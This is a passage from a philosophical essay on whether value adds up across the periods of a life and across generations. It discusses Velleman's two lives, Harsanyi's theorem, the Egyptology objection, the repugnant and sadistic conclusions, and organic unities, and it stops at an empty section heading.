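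These preferences depend on where the sequence begins and ends. Loewenstein and Prelec asked another 101 visitors when they would use two restaurant coupons. The median delay before the second dinner was more than three times as long for people whose coupons expired in two years as for people whose coupons had no expiry date. An expiry date only removes options, so it should not make people wait longer. The researchers think the two-year limit made people spread their dinners over two years, while those without a limit had a shorter period in mind.

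People may prefer improvement partly because of feelings that a sum over time can include. They enjoy looking forward to a good meal and dread visiting an unpleasant relative. They also get used to what they have, so a fall feels like a loss and a rise feels like a gain. Each of these feelings happens at a particular time, so it can be counted in the value of that time. If someone spends three weeks looking forward to a dinner, that pleasure is part of the value of those three weeks, and delaying the dinner adds to the total. This explanation would not cover someone who cares about the pattern for its own sake, and the dinner experiments cannot distinguish that motive from these feelings.

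### Gambles, health and habits

Economists have also tested whether people mind having their good periods, or their bad ones, all together. They offer choices like the pair of coin flips, which give each period the same odds but differ in whether the periods turn out alike. Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström (2018) ran such experiments with adults in Denmark and found that they tended to prefer the flip in which the periods differ. This preference is inconsistent with maximizing the expected sum of period values, although the same people might still rank histories that involve no risk by a sum.

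Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by giving each year a weight between 0 for death and 1 for full health, then adding the weights, so ten years at 0.5 count as much as five years in full health. Han Bleichrodt and Martin Filko (2008) tested this model with health that changes over time. Their results supported it for groups, but less so for individuals. The model may be good enough for a health service that compares treatments across thousands of patients, since their departures from the sum can partly offset each other, but it is less helpful for a patient who cares whether the bad years come first.

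The earlier example of habit formation subtracted half of past consumption from present consumption. Tomas Havranek, Marek Rusnak and Anna Sokolova (2017) collected 597 published estimates of this fraction and found an average of 0.4. Studies of whole economies gave about 0.6, and studies of individual households only about 0.1. The household figure is more relevant to how one period of a person's life affects another, and it suggests that the effect is weak.

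### Rating whole lives

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which participants rated how desirable different complete lives were. They rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as better when it was followed by some years that were still bad, but less so. The researchers named these the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24, and the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

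Averaging would produce both effects. Adding five years worth 6 each to thirty years worth 10 each raises the total from 300 to 330 but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.4. If the years are worth −6 and −10 instead, the extra years make the total worse but the average better.

The participants were rating strangers from brief descriptions, and they may have used the same shortcut as the students in the cold-water experiment, who also neglected duration. Few people with a good life would refuse five more mildly pleasant years for the sake of a higher average. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) gives another reason for caution. Its participants changed their ratings of a life in response to events after the person's death. That is defensible for ratings of how good the life was, for example if the person's unfinished work later succeeded.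 But ratings of how happy the life was also changed, and nothing that happens after a death can change how the person felt. So people's ratings of a whole life seem to mix several questions, and a strong ending can influence the answers to all of them.

### Two lives with the same sum

Philosophers have defended the importance of a life's shape without relying on such ratings. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood and early struggles to success and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a happy childhood and early triumphs to a miserable old age. Each moment of one life has an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. He needs only the weaker claim that this opinion is reasonable, because additive well-being would rule it out from the start.

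Velleman does not think that later years count for more just because they are later. He imagines a politician who will have ten successful years and must choose, knowing nothing else, whether to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent unless he learned that the later success would follow a long climb, or that the earlier success would come just before a collapse. A sum that gives later years more weight would therefore not capture why the timing matters to him.

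Velleman thinks later events matter because they change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose the politician's years of struggle end with either an election victory or a lottery win that lets him retire. Even if he would be equally happy afterward, the victory rewards his efforts, whereas the lottery win makes them pointless. Velleman also describes two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by years of contentment. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, while the other stays and the troubled years become the foundation of a happy marriage. Their day-to-day well-being is the same, but Velleman thinks the second life may be better because its bad years contributed to the later happiness.

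Velleman thinks the story of effort rewarded explains this better than the fact that the person who stayed got what they had wanted. To separate the two explanations, he supposes that both people had also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with somebody new, but had never acted on that desire. Each life then satisfies one of the two old desires and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the life in which the effort paid off.

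If Velleman is right, the best choice now can depend on the past in a way that future feelings do not explain. Someone who has put ten years into a marriage would have a reason to save it that someone with the same prospects but no such past would not. Economists usually warn against this reasoning, because people who count what they have already put into a project often stay with it when they should abandon it. Velleman's case avoids this harm because he stipulates that both futures are equally happy. But for that reason, the case shows only that a better life story can break a tie, and not how many years of happiness a person should give up for one.

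### Can a sum include the story of a life?

Someone who values a life by adding up its periods might reply that its shape matters only through feelings and consequences. People who decline usually remember better times and suffer from the comparison, so it is hard to imagine a decline without this extra suffering. Velleman considers a related reply, that people secretly assume highs and lows are more intense later in life. He answers that people would not give this as their reason. They would say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal.

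People's stated reasons are weak evidence here. After choosing, the students in the cold-water experiment tended to mistakenly rate the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall. The tendency to judge by endings could make the improving life seem better even to someone who accepts that the sums are equal, so we have reason to trust the comparison of the two lives less. The marriage example is harder to dismiss because both lives get better and end equally well, and they differ only in how the good years are connected to the bad ones.

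The alternative is to accept that the meaning of events matters and include it in the value of each period. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports a move like this, suggesting that if a person's preferences over a list of features are not separable, the list may leave out something the person basically cares about. Here, the missing item could be success that rewards earlier effort. An evaluator could give the election victory a higher value than the lottery win in the year it happens, and then add up the years.

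As with the wine drinker's days, the years can still be summed, but only if the value of one year can depend on earlier ones. The difficulty is greater when a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one. If a politician's career collapses at 50, his victory at 35 becomes the prelude to a failure. An evaluator who counts that meaning as part of the value of the year he was 35 must then lower that value 15 years later. Velleman rejects this for momentary well-being, because later failure cannot change how well a person was doing at the time. The evaluator could instead record the whole loss at 50, but its size would still depend on what happened at 35.

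Velleman also objects that the sum treats early happiness like money in the bank. He says that after reading about the first fifteen years of someone's life, we do not think of those years as credits or debits that will necessarily appear in the final account. But many people might welcome the idea that those years count whatever happens later. A parent whose child dies at fifteen may find it important that the child had fifteen happy years and that the death did not take them away. Here the additive view seems closer to what people care about than the view that the ending changes everything before it. A person could reasonably hold that most of a life's value adds up and that its story makes a further difference.

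### From one life to many generations

The case against adding up the periods of a life depends on one person living through them all. The same person struggles and later succeeds, or remembers the good years while living through the bad ones. Nobody lives through all of a civilisation that lasts for centuries, so we can learn almost nothing about the worth of its history from peak-end memory. Parents can pass habits and expectations to their children, so people born after a long boom may suffer more from a decline, but an additive evaluator can count that suffering when it happens.

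The experimental findings on planned sequences are also hard to extend to centuries. The preference for improvement nearly disappeared when two visits were six months apart, and the preferred spacing of dinners depended on an expiry date. Nobody has a comparable way to mark the beginning and end of human history. People might still make considered judgments about such long sequences, but we cannot infer those judgments from the dinner experiments.

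Velleman's argument could apply to projects that outlive the people who work on them, such as building a cathedral or campaigning against slavery, because later success might make the earlier efforts worthwhile. But he is writing about what is good for a person, and it is not obvious that a civilisation has a good of its own. To extend his argument to humanity's history, we would have to either apply it to the people whose projects succeed or fail after their deaths, or argue separately that the shape of that history matters in itself.

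Even if the value of each life depends on its shape, the value of a population could still be the sum of the values of its lives. Suppose a disaster ruins one decade but does no lasting damage. For people who were old at the time, it may turn a successful life into one that ends badly, which is a greater loss than ten years of well-being. For people who were young, it may become a hardship they recover from. Someone born a century later did not live through that decade, so nothing in Velleman's argument implies that their life is worth less.

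## Does value add up across people and generations?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that the value of a population is a sum over its members. In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) distinguish three of his arguments. One starts from how people should choose between gambles, and another from separability across people. Economists have since extended the separability argument to populations whose size can change, as it does over generations.

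In both arguments, the parts of a history are whole lives. The lifetime welfare of person i is ui, which is 0 for a life exactly as good as one without any experiences. Neither argument specifies what makes a life go well, including whether its shape matters.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 has three premises. Each individual ranks gambles by expected utility. The group does the same. The group also obeys the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option, or everyone is indifferent, the group ranking agrees. As Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, states the result, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

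W = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun,

plus perhaps a constant. Suppose for now that each person's utility equals their lifetime welfare.

By the Pareto principle, W can depend only on the individual utilities, because if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. Now take two people and a fair coin flip that gives them utilities of (20, 0) on heads and (0, 20) on tails, a small version of an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Each person's expected utility is 10, so both are indifferent between the flip and a sure (10, 10), and the group must be indifferent as well. But the group also values the flip at its expected utility, halfway between W(20, 0) and W(0, 20). Therefore

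W(10, 10) = ½W(20, 0) + ½W(0, 20).

The same reasoning works for any outcomes and any odds, so the W of an average is always the average of the Ws. Only weighted sums, plus a possible constant, have this property. If the group also treats the two people alike, (20, 0) and (0, 20) are equally good, and each is as good as (10, 10).

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the utilities in the sum are amounts of welfare. They represent people's choices between gambles, and cautious people might have utilities equal to the square root of their welfare. The total would still be a sum over people, but it would add up square roots, so a gain in welfare would count for more when it went to someone who is badly off.

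### Fair chances, equal outcomes and shared beliefs

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's group cannot care about fair chances. Many people would rather flip the coin than give (20, 0) to the first person for certain, because the flip gives both people a chance. A group that maximises expected utility can't prefer the flip, since both of its outcomes are as good as (20, 0). Zuber notes that those who agree with Diamond then have to deal with time consistency. If the coin lands on heads, the group has (20, 0), and by the same preference it would rather flip again.

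Other egalitarians prefer (10, 10) to the flip because the flip is certain to leave one person with nothing. A group with this preference can still maximise expected utility, but it violates the Pareto principle because it prefers one option when all its members are indifferent between the two. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a weaker version of the principle for such cases.

The Pareto principle is also less attractive when people have different beliefs. Suppose two neighbours both support a dam, one because she wants the river higher and expects the dam to raise it, the other because he wants it lower and expects the dam to lower it. At least one of them is wrong about what the dam will do. Zuber proves, for a wide class of preferences, that a group can satisfy the Pareto principle under uncertainty only if all its members maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.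 Few groups meet that condition when judging how likely a catastrophe is. Some theorists therefore apply the Pareto principle only where beliefs agree, but Zuber points out that group utility generally remains a weighted sum even then.

Giving up expected utility may not be enough to avoid an additive objective, because *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives one from weaker premises about dominance. The group premise is roughly that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world. The individual premise, which covers only people who are certain to exist, is that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every level of welfare, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level. Diamond's preference for the coin flip conflicts with the group premise,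 because the outcome is exactly as good as (20, 0) whichever way the coin lands.

Many people also deny that only welfare matters. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions human rights violations, which most non-utilitarians think make an outcome worse even if everyone is indifferent. But this is a reason to add terms to the sum and doesn't show that the terms interact. The egalitarian objections are more serious for additivity because they imply that the harm of one person's loss depends on how well off others are.

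### The ancient Egyptians

Average utilitarianism ranks histories by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) trace a well-known objection to this view to Jeff McMahan in 1981. They trace the ancient Egyptians example used to illustrate it to Derek Parfit in 1984. Suppose a couple could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 5 without affecting anyone else. Four other people are alive, each with a welfare of 6, and the only people who lived before them were four Egyptians.

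| Welfare of each Egyptian | Average without the child | Average with the child | Average view's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.11 | Better to have the child |
| 8 | 7.00 | 6.78 | Worse to have the child |

The child's life and the lives of everyone now alive are the same in both rows. The couple would have to study Egyptology to find out whether having the child makes things better. Average utilitarianism is therefore a history-dependent objective, and it depends on history that seems irrelevant to the decision.

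In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) use a condition they call independence of the utilities of the dead. If the dead were equally well off in two histories, how well off they were should not affect which history is better. The condition still allows the past to matter, and in the working-paper version they conclude that history must matter to some extent for a principle to be ethically acceptable.

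An example in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) shows one reason to make objectives depend on history. If we average welfare over the people alive in a single period, painlessly killing someone whose welfare is below the average raises the average. The victim still belongs to the population if we count lifetime welfare instead, and now has a shorter life. To judge such a choice, an evaluator has to keep track of people who have died.

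The 2001 paper also defends a stronger condition, under which even the existence of unaffected people is irrelevant. In its example, colonists travel to a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth. Neither group can affect the other any more, so it would be odd if the colonists had to know how many people live on Earth to choose well. The condition also has a practical advantage, because nobody knows how many people lived in the distant past or how well off they were.

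### From separability to a formula

The stronger condition leads to a sum. When the number of people is fixed at three or more, Debreu's theorem can be applied with people in place of periods. Given completeness, continuity and the Pareto principle, separability then yields a sum of transformed welfare levels, and impartiality requires the same transformation g for everyone.

Now let the population size vary. The critical level c is the welfare at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes a history neither better nor worse. If adding someone at c is neutral for one population, separability makes it neutral for every population. We can therefore compare a small population with a large one by adding imaginary people at c to the small one until the numbers match. This gives

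V = Σ[g(ui) − g(c)].

Blackorby and colleagues report that no other rules satisfy their basic conditions and this form of separability. The basic conditions also rule out discounting the welfare of later generations, because the Pareto principle makes two histories equally good if they contain the same people and each person's life is equally good in both, even if their birth dates differ. This is an argument against discounting out of impatience, but not against survival weights.

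### Six views of one generation's disaster

Different choices of g and c give the main additive views. Total utilitarianism adds up welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism first subtracts c from each person's lifetime welfare. Prioritarianism uses a g that rises more slowly as welfare increases, so benefits to the worse off count for more.

Non-additive views include variable-value views, which multiply average welfare by a factor that grows more slowly than the population, and egalitarian views, which may subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare.

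Suppose a history has three generations of ten people each, and everyone in the middle generation would have a welfare of 9 without a disaster. One of two disasters could strike that generation. Hardship lowers all ten people to 4, while the other disaster prevents five of the ten births and leaves the remaining five people at 9. The table shows how much each disaster changes the value of the history when everyone in the other two generations is at 16 and when they are all at 4. The rows use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

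| View | Value of a history | Hardship, others at 16 | Hardship, others at 4 | Fewer births, others at 16 | Fewer births, others at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Σui | −50 | −50 | −45 | −45 |
| Critical-level, c = 4 | Σ(ui − c) | −50 | −50 | −25 | −25 |
| Prioritarian | Σ√ui | −10 | −10 | −15 | −15 |
| Average | ū = Σui/n | −1.7 | −1.7 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Variable-value | ū√n | −9.1 | −9.1 | −1.9 | −6.0 |
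| Egalitarian | Σui − ½Σ\|ui − ū\| | −83 | −17 | −26 | −32 |

Under the total, critical-level and prioritarian views, the loss from hardship or fewer births does not depend on how well the other generations do. Under the average and variable-value views, the loss from fewer births does depend on it, but the loss from hardship does not. When the other generations are at 16, fewer births are an improvement under the average view. Under the egalitarian view, hardship is about five times as bad when the other generations are at 16 as when they are at 4, because it widens the gap between generations in the first case and closes it in the second. These contrasts come from a small population, and Tarsney and Thomas show that many non-additive views behave much like additive ones when a decision leaves most people unaffected.

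Adding up lives is different from adding up moments. The critical-level view subtracts a constant c from the welfare of each life, so one person who lives for 80 years at a welfare of 1 per year contributes 80 − c, while two people who live 40 years each, one after the other, contribute 80 − 2c. If c is positive, the single long life is better, as Broome thought it should be. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, objects that this makes the value of a history depend on what counts as one life. If a person's total amnesia ended one life and began another, the history would lose c without any moment in it being worse. He thinks this favours the total view.

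Prioritarianism over whole lives can also require an evaluator to consider people's pasts. Suppose a doctor can give 5 more units of welfare to one of two patients with the same prospects. The first has had a lifetime welfare of 4 so far, and the second has had 31. Under the square-root formula, helping the first adds 1 to the total, and helping the second adds about 0.4. The doctor can't make this choice from the patients' present condition alone, even though the objective is additive across people.

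### Adding up generations instead of people

Value could be summed across generations but averaged within each one. Kalle Grill defends a view of this kind, on which a population's value is the sum of each birth cohort's average lifetime welfare. A disaster that made one generation worse off would not change what the others contribute to the total. The distant past would not affect whether a couple should have a child, because the child would count only toward the average of its own cohort. Climate economists often use similar formulas, though Tarsney and colleagues think they do so mostly out of convenience and habit.

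Tarsney and colleagues reply that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant as ancestors. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child could not contact the Egyptians of her time. On Grill's view, their prosperity could still make it worse for her to have a child with a good life.

They also show that the view can favour a change that harms everyone. In history A, two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person with welfare 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, so the value is 37. In history B, the person at 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone's welfare is 1 lower. The first period now contains only the person at 30, and the second contains people at 10 and 20. The averages are 30 and 15, so the value rises to 45. Under the total view, the value falls from 63 to 60.

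Grill's formula is additive across periods, so additivity across periods alone doesn't make an objective reasonable. The example is a reason to start with people and to add up generations only by adding up the lives in them.

### The price of ignoring the past

Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, derive it without assuming additivity, although many people take it as a reason to reject adding up welfare across people.

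Their proof can start with ten people at a welfare level of 100 and add 990 people at 1. If an extra life worth living always makes things better, this is an improvement. The thousand people now have an average welfare of 1.99. If an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total, putting everyone at 1.99 doesn't make things worse, and raising them all to 2 makes things better. So a thousand people at 2 are better than ten people at 100. The same steps work for any higher starting level and any lower final level above 0.

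Anyone who accepts the step about equality, as egalitarians do, can avoid the conclusion only by denying that an extra life worth living always makes things better. An additive view can deny this by setting a positive critical level c. But if c is 30, one person at −30 contributes −60 and four people at 10 contribute −80, so a world with one miserable person is better than a world with four people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. The average view has a similar problem when we add people to an existing population. If ten people are at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, and adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so the average view implies that adding the person with the bad life is better.

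Blackorby and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying their basic conditions can meet four further requirements at once: avoiding the repugnant conclusion, avoiding the sadistic conclusion, never favouring the creation of lives not worth living, and ignoring the welfare of unaffected people. They construct rules that meet all but the last. One such rule subtracts 2 per person from total welfare when average welfare is above 2, and uses a different formula when the average is lower.

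They test it on a parent who can either put all the available resources into one child, which gives welfare levels of 6 and 5, or have a second child, which gives levels of 6, 0 and 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago. If Euclid's welfare was 10, the one-child family is better, with a value of 15 rather than 14. If it was −14, the two-child family is better, with a value of −3 rather than −4. So someone who wants to avoid both conclusions may have to accept that how many children the parent should have depends on Euclid's welfare.

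Blackorby and colleagues prefer to keep separability and a positive critical level, and accept the sadistic conclusion. Others may find it less absurd to consult the distant past than to rank a miserable life above several good ones. The repugnant conclusion does not refute additivity, since the available ways of avoiding it also have objectionable implications.

### When other people's lives seem relevant

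The Egyptology objection is persuasive because the Egyptians have so little to do with the couple's child. It is less persuasive when the unaffected people are the child's neighbours. Relational egalitarians think inequality is bad between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create a person with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than everyone else in the community. Tarsney and colleagues say that some may find this implausible, but for a different reason than in the Egyptian case. They don't claim that anyone persuaded by the Egyptian case must accept full separability.

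A relational egalitarian can therefore deny that value adds up across people within a society and still treat distant centuries separately. Nobody alive now shares a community with the victims of a disaster that ruined one generation a thousand years ago and left no trace. But if the disaster ruined the previous generation, many of its victims are the parents of people alive now, and the inequality between the two generations may matter.

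We can't turn this into a simple sum over societies, because these relationships form chains. You may have such a relationship with your parents, and they with theirs, all the way back to ancient Egypt, without having one with any ancient Egyptian. Any date we chose for dividing history into separate societies would separate some people who have such a relationship. Relational egalitarianism therefore gives us a reason to treat the sum as an approximation that improves as the people become less connected.

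### Is there a sum of well-being?

All the formulas so far treat welfare as a number, but the philosopher Jacob Nebel doubts that we can take sums of it for granted. On the Mohs scale of hardness, diamond scores 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but that doesn't make diamond as hard as topaz and gypsum added together. The Celsius scale is more informative because differences between temperatures are meaningful, but two rooms at 2 degrees don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel explains that well-being may be like temperature. We might be able to compare people's gains and losses without there being any total amount of well-being.

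We can add lengths because laying two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Nebel looks for a similar operation on lives, such as living them one after another or alongside each other. One condition it would have to satisfy is a form of separability. For rods, this means that if one is longer than another, it is still longer after we attach the same third rod to both. Nebel finds that every proposal he considers depends on highly controversial claims about what is good. He concludes that a sum of well-being is harder to make sense of than philosophers have assumed, but not that there is no such sum.

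This doubt matters less for disasters that harm a generation without changing who is born. An evaluator then only needs to add up losses, which requires only that we can compare differences in welfare between people. If a disaster prevents births, the evaluator has to know whether the missing lives would have been above or below some level of welfare, and the choice of that level matters. Nebel objects that calling a level zero doesn't make it zero well-being, just as water at 0 degrees Celsius still has a temperature.

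A defender of the critical-level formula can reply that the ranking of histories determines c, which is the level of well-being at which an extra life makes a history neither better nor worse. The formula then represents judgments about which histories are better, and it doesn't have to measure how much well-being a history contains. But a defender who says this gives up the simple explanation that one history is better because it contains more well-being.

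One might also doubt that additivity makes any difference to which histories are better. If only the values of whole histories matter, perhaps we can always choose values for the parts that add up to them. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity is significant only when the parts and wholes are complete, meaning roughly that they can exist independently. For example, a tabletop is complete because it can exist without the rest of the table, but the property of being red is incomplete because nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.

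An example with two generations, A and B, shows why completeness matters. If a world could contain only A, then A is a possible whole history as well as a part of one, so we can't choose its value just to make a sum work. Suppose a world with only A is worth 10, a world with only B is worth 10, and a world with both is worth 15. If each generation keeps the value it has alone, then value isn't additive. G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values.

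Only some combinations of generations could make up a real history. History could have ended after the first generation, but it could not have contained only the tenth, because the tenth depended on the nine before it. Additivity across generations therefore has definite implications for the value of ending history early, but its implications for the value of a later generation by itself depend on comparisons with histories that could never happen.

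## Can a catastrophe in one time or place spoil the rest?

If value is additive, a century of horror lowers the total only through that century's own contribution, and the good centuries around it keep their value. On several other views the loss can be larger, because what one period adds depends on what the others contain. These views differ widely in how far the damage spreads, and some imply that a local catastrophe matters less than it would if value were additive.

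### Wholes and their parts

Moore's example of an organic unity in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody perceives has little or no value, and awareness by itself isn't worth much either, since people are aware of many things without this being especially good. Yet awareness of beauty is very valuable, so Moore concluded that the combination is worth more than the sum of its parts. He thought two bad things could likewise be much worse together than the sum of their separate badness. Many philosophers have accepted this principle of organic unities, although *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

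By Moore's principle, a history could be much worse than its periods are when taken one at a time. But Moore also held that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. A happy century is therefore exactly as good in a history that ends in ruin as in one that ends well. Any further loss belongs to the history as a whole, whose value is

V = v1 + v2 + ... + vT + W,

where W measures how well or badly the periods go together. Moore put no general limit on W. To find out how much extra damage a catastrophe does, we need to know which relations between periods matter.

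### Progress and decline

One candidate is progress. Franz Brentano, whom Heathwood (2013) names in *Organic Unities* as the main philosopher to have discussed such wholes before Moore, thought that improvement was good in itself. Masny, in *The Shape of History*, tests this idea on two histories that resemble Velleman's two lives. One runs from hardship to flourishing, and the other has the same periods in reverse. Many people feel that the improving history is better, even if the same people live in both, and each person is as well off in one as in the other but lives at a different time.

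Masny then borrows a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation, like mayflies, dies before the next one hatches. In one version, storms and earthquakes slowly become rarer, so each generation does better than the last, and in another they slowly become more common, so each does worse. Masny finds these two histories equally good. He also thinks a history in which food becomes tastier over the millennia is no better than one in which it becomes blander. If these judgments are right, a pattern of improvement has no value in itself.

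He also doubts that Velleman's account of a single life extends to humanity. A person may make up for their own misfortune by learning from it. Later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but this doesn't cancel what the victims suffered.

Masny's own explanation is that people have reason to conserve certain valuable things, such as languages, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality, and that failing to do so is bad in itself. Declining histories usually contain more of these failures. He compares a society that becomes equal by luck, after it discovers new resources, with one that starts equal and loses its equality through neglect. The second history seems worse, even if both contain the same amount of equality.

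On this account, the damage from a catastrophe doesn't spread far. If people burn a library, the history loses whatever good the library would have done, and their failure to look after it makes the history somewhat worse still. If an unforeseeable volcanic eruption destroys the library, nobody has failed to look after it, so there is no extra loss. An additive evaluator can accept nearly all of this, because the burning happens at a particular time and its badness can be counted in that period. To count it, the evaluator only needs to know that the library existed then.

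Counting these failures can still change decisions. Masny imagines a resource that would greatly improve life everywhere but will eventually run out. If using it early or late produced the same total, and only the total mattered, the two would be equally good. But Masny recommends saving most of it for later generations, so that they can sustain what they inherit.

### Debts to the past

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that letting humanity die out would wrong our forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many of them sacrificed their lives or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She adds that the argument assumes, without support,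 that bringing people into existence can benefit them. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's related idea that extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished.

Here a late catastrophe can change the significance of much earlier events, but only some catastrophes do. People who recover from a bad century can still enjoy what their forebears worked for and finish what those forebears started. Even extinction would not make every sacrifice pointless, because a marsh that a farmer drained for posterity may already have fed ten generations.

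An additive evaluator could count the betrayal of past generations as a bad event at the time it happens, but how bad it is depends on what those generations gave up. Two civilisations with the same resources and prospects would then have different reasons to carry on if the ancestors of one had sacrificed more. This objective is therefore history-dependent, even though the betrayal happens at a particular time.

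### Adding the missing item

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends a general version of the additive reply. He argues that when values seem not to add up, we have left one out, and that they add up once we include it. He likes cycling and he likes music, but he doesn't like both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. Kant supposedly thought happiness valuable in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, and Schwarz suggests that Kant also cared about people getting what they deserve.

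This is the same method as redescribing the wine drinker's days, and Schwarz grants that it can fit any ranking of complete outcomes. He treats additivity as a rule for organising our thinking about value, not as a substantive claim.

Even a more informative list may not protect the rest of a history from a catastrophe, because Schwarz adds up features and a feature can span many periods. Suppose ten periods are worth 10 each, and an evaluator adds 1,000 if the history ends well. A disaster in the last period then reduces the value from 1,100 to 90. The value is still a sum of features, but one bad period has removed over 90 per cent of it. So the reply is substantive across time only when each feature belongs to a single period, as the burning of the library does, and not when a bad ending changes the worth of everything before it.

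Redescription can also violate an assumption of the theorems that derive a sum from separability. One of Schwarz's readers pointed out that these theorems require the possible values of each item to have no gaps. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the values for desert and happiness together may fall into two separate ranges, and then the usual proof doesn't apply.

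### Suffering that nothing outweighs

A lexical view may seem to be the clearest case of a catastrophe spoiling the rest. An evaluator who holds this view first compares how much extreme suffering two histories contain, and considers everything else only to break ties. No number of happy centuries could then make up for the torture of one more person.

Suppose a plague in period four causes 5 units of extreme suffering. The other periods contain 90 units of good if people recover and 30 if they don't. A third history has only 10 units of good, but it is the best of the three because it has no extreme suffering. The history with recovery is still better than the one without it, because both contain the same extreme suffering and the amount of good breaks the tie. The evaluator adds up the suffering and the good separately, and the shared past cancels from both sums.

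Lexical views can therefore be separable, but they fail Debreu's continuity condition, like the evaluator who looked at the second period only to break ties. An additive evaluator can approximate a lexical view by giving extreme suffering an enormous negative value. Enough good could then outweigh the suffering, which a committed defender of the lexical view will not accept. Redescribing the periods doesn't help here, because the two sides agree about what each period contains but disagree about how much it matters.

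On a different view, extreme suffering ruins a history, so that nothing else in it counts. That would make recovery from the plague worthless. It would also make everything we do now worthless, because human history already contains extreme suffering.

### When one factor fails

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would be nearly as good as the best feasible one. They suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones might then have little value because it lacks diversity.

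In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. In another, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03, and even a future that beats 99.9 per cent of the others has a product of about 0.48. Very good futures are rare in this model because a single low score removes most of the value.

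These factors are features of a whole civilisation, not separate periods or places within it. Moorhouse and MacAskill count even total utilitarianism as an example, because a vast population contributes almost nothing if it consists of the wrong kind of beings. Total welfare is the number of lives times their average welfare, but it is also the sum of the welfare in each life. A product of factors is therefore compatible with a sum over periods.

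Suppose happiness, freedom and diversity each score 0.9 in all ten periods of a history, so each period is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If freedom falls to 0.1 in one period, that period is worth 0.081.

| Where freedom falls to 0.1 | Multiply factors within each period, then add periods | Multiply the ten period values |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.29 | 0.042 |
| Period four only | 6.64 | 0.0047 |
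| All ten periods | 0.81 | 0.00000000001 |

One unfree period reduces total value by 9 per cent if we add the periods and by 89 per cent if we multiply them. If freedom fails in every period, the sum also falls by 89 per cent. Multiplying factors within each period therefore gives us reason to worry about mistakes that last or affect a whole civilisation, such as bad rules for dividing up other star systems, but no reason to think that one ruined century spoils the next.

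Someone could instead average each factor over all of history and then multiply the averages. This rule isn't additive across periods, but it limits the damage. If all three factors fell to 0 in period four, each average would fall by a tenth and the value by 27 per cent. One event could do more damage only if it destroyed a factor permanently. For example, one of the factors might be never having committed genocide. People have already committed genocide, so the product would be 0 whatever we did next.

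The additive reply works well as long as we can score the factors period by period. But if diversity means the variety of all the lives ever lived, we can score it only for the whole history, so there are no period scores to add.

### A ceiling on value

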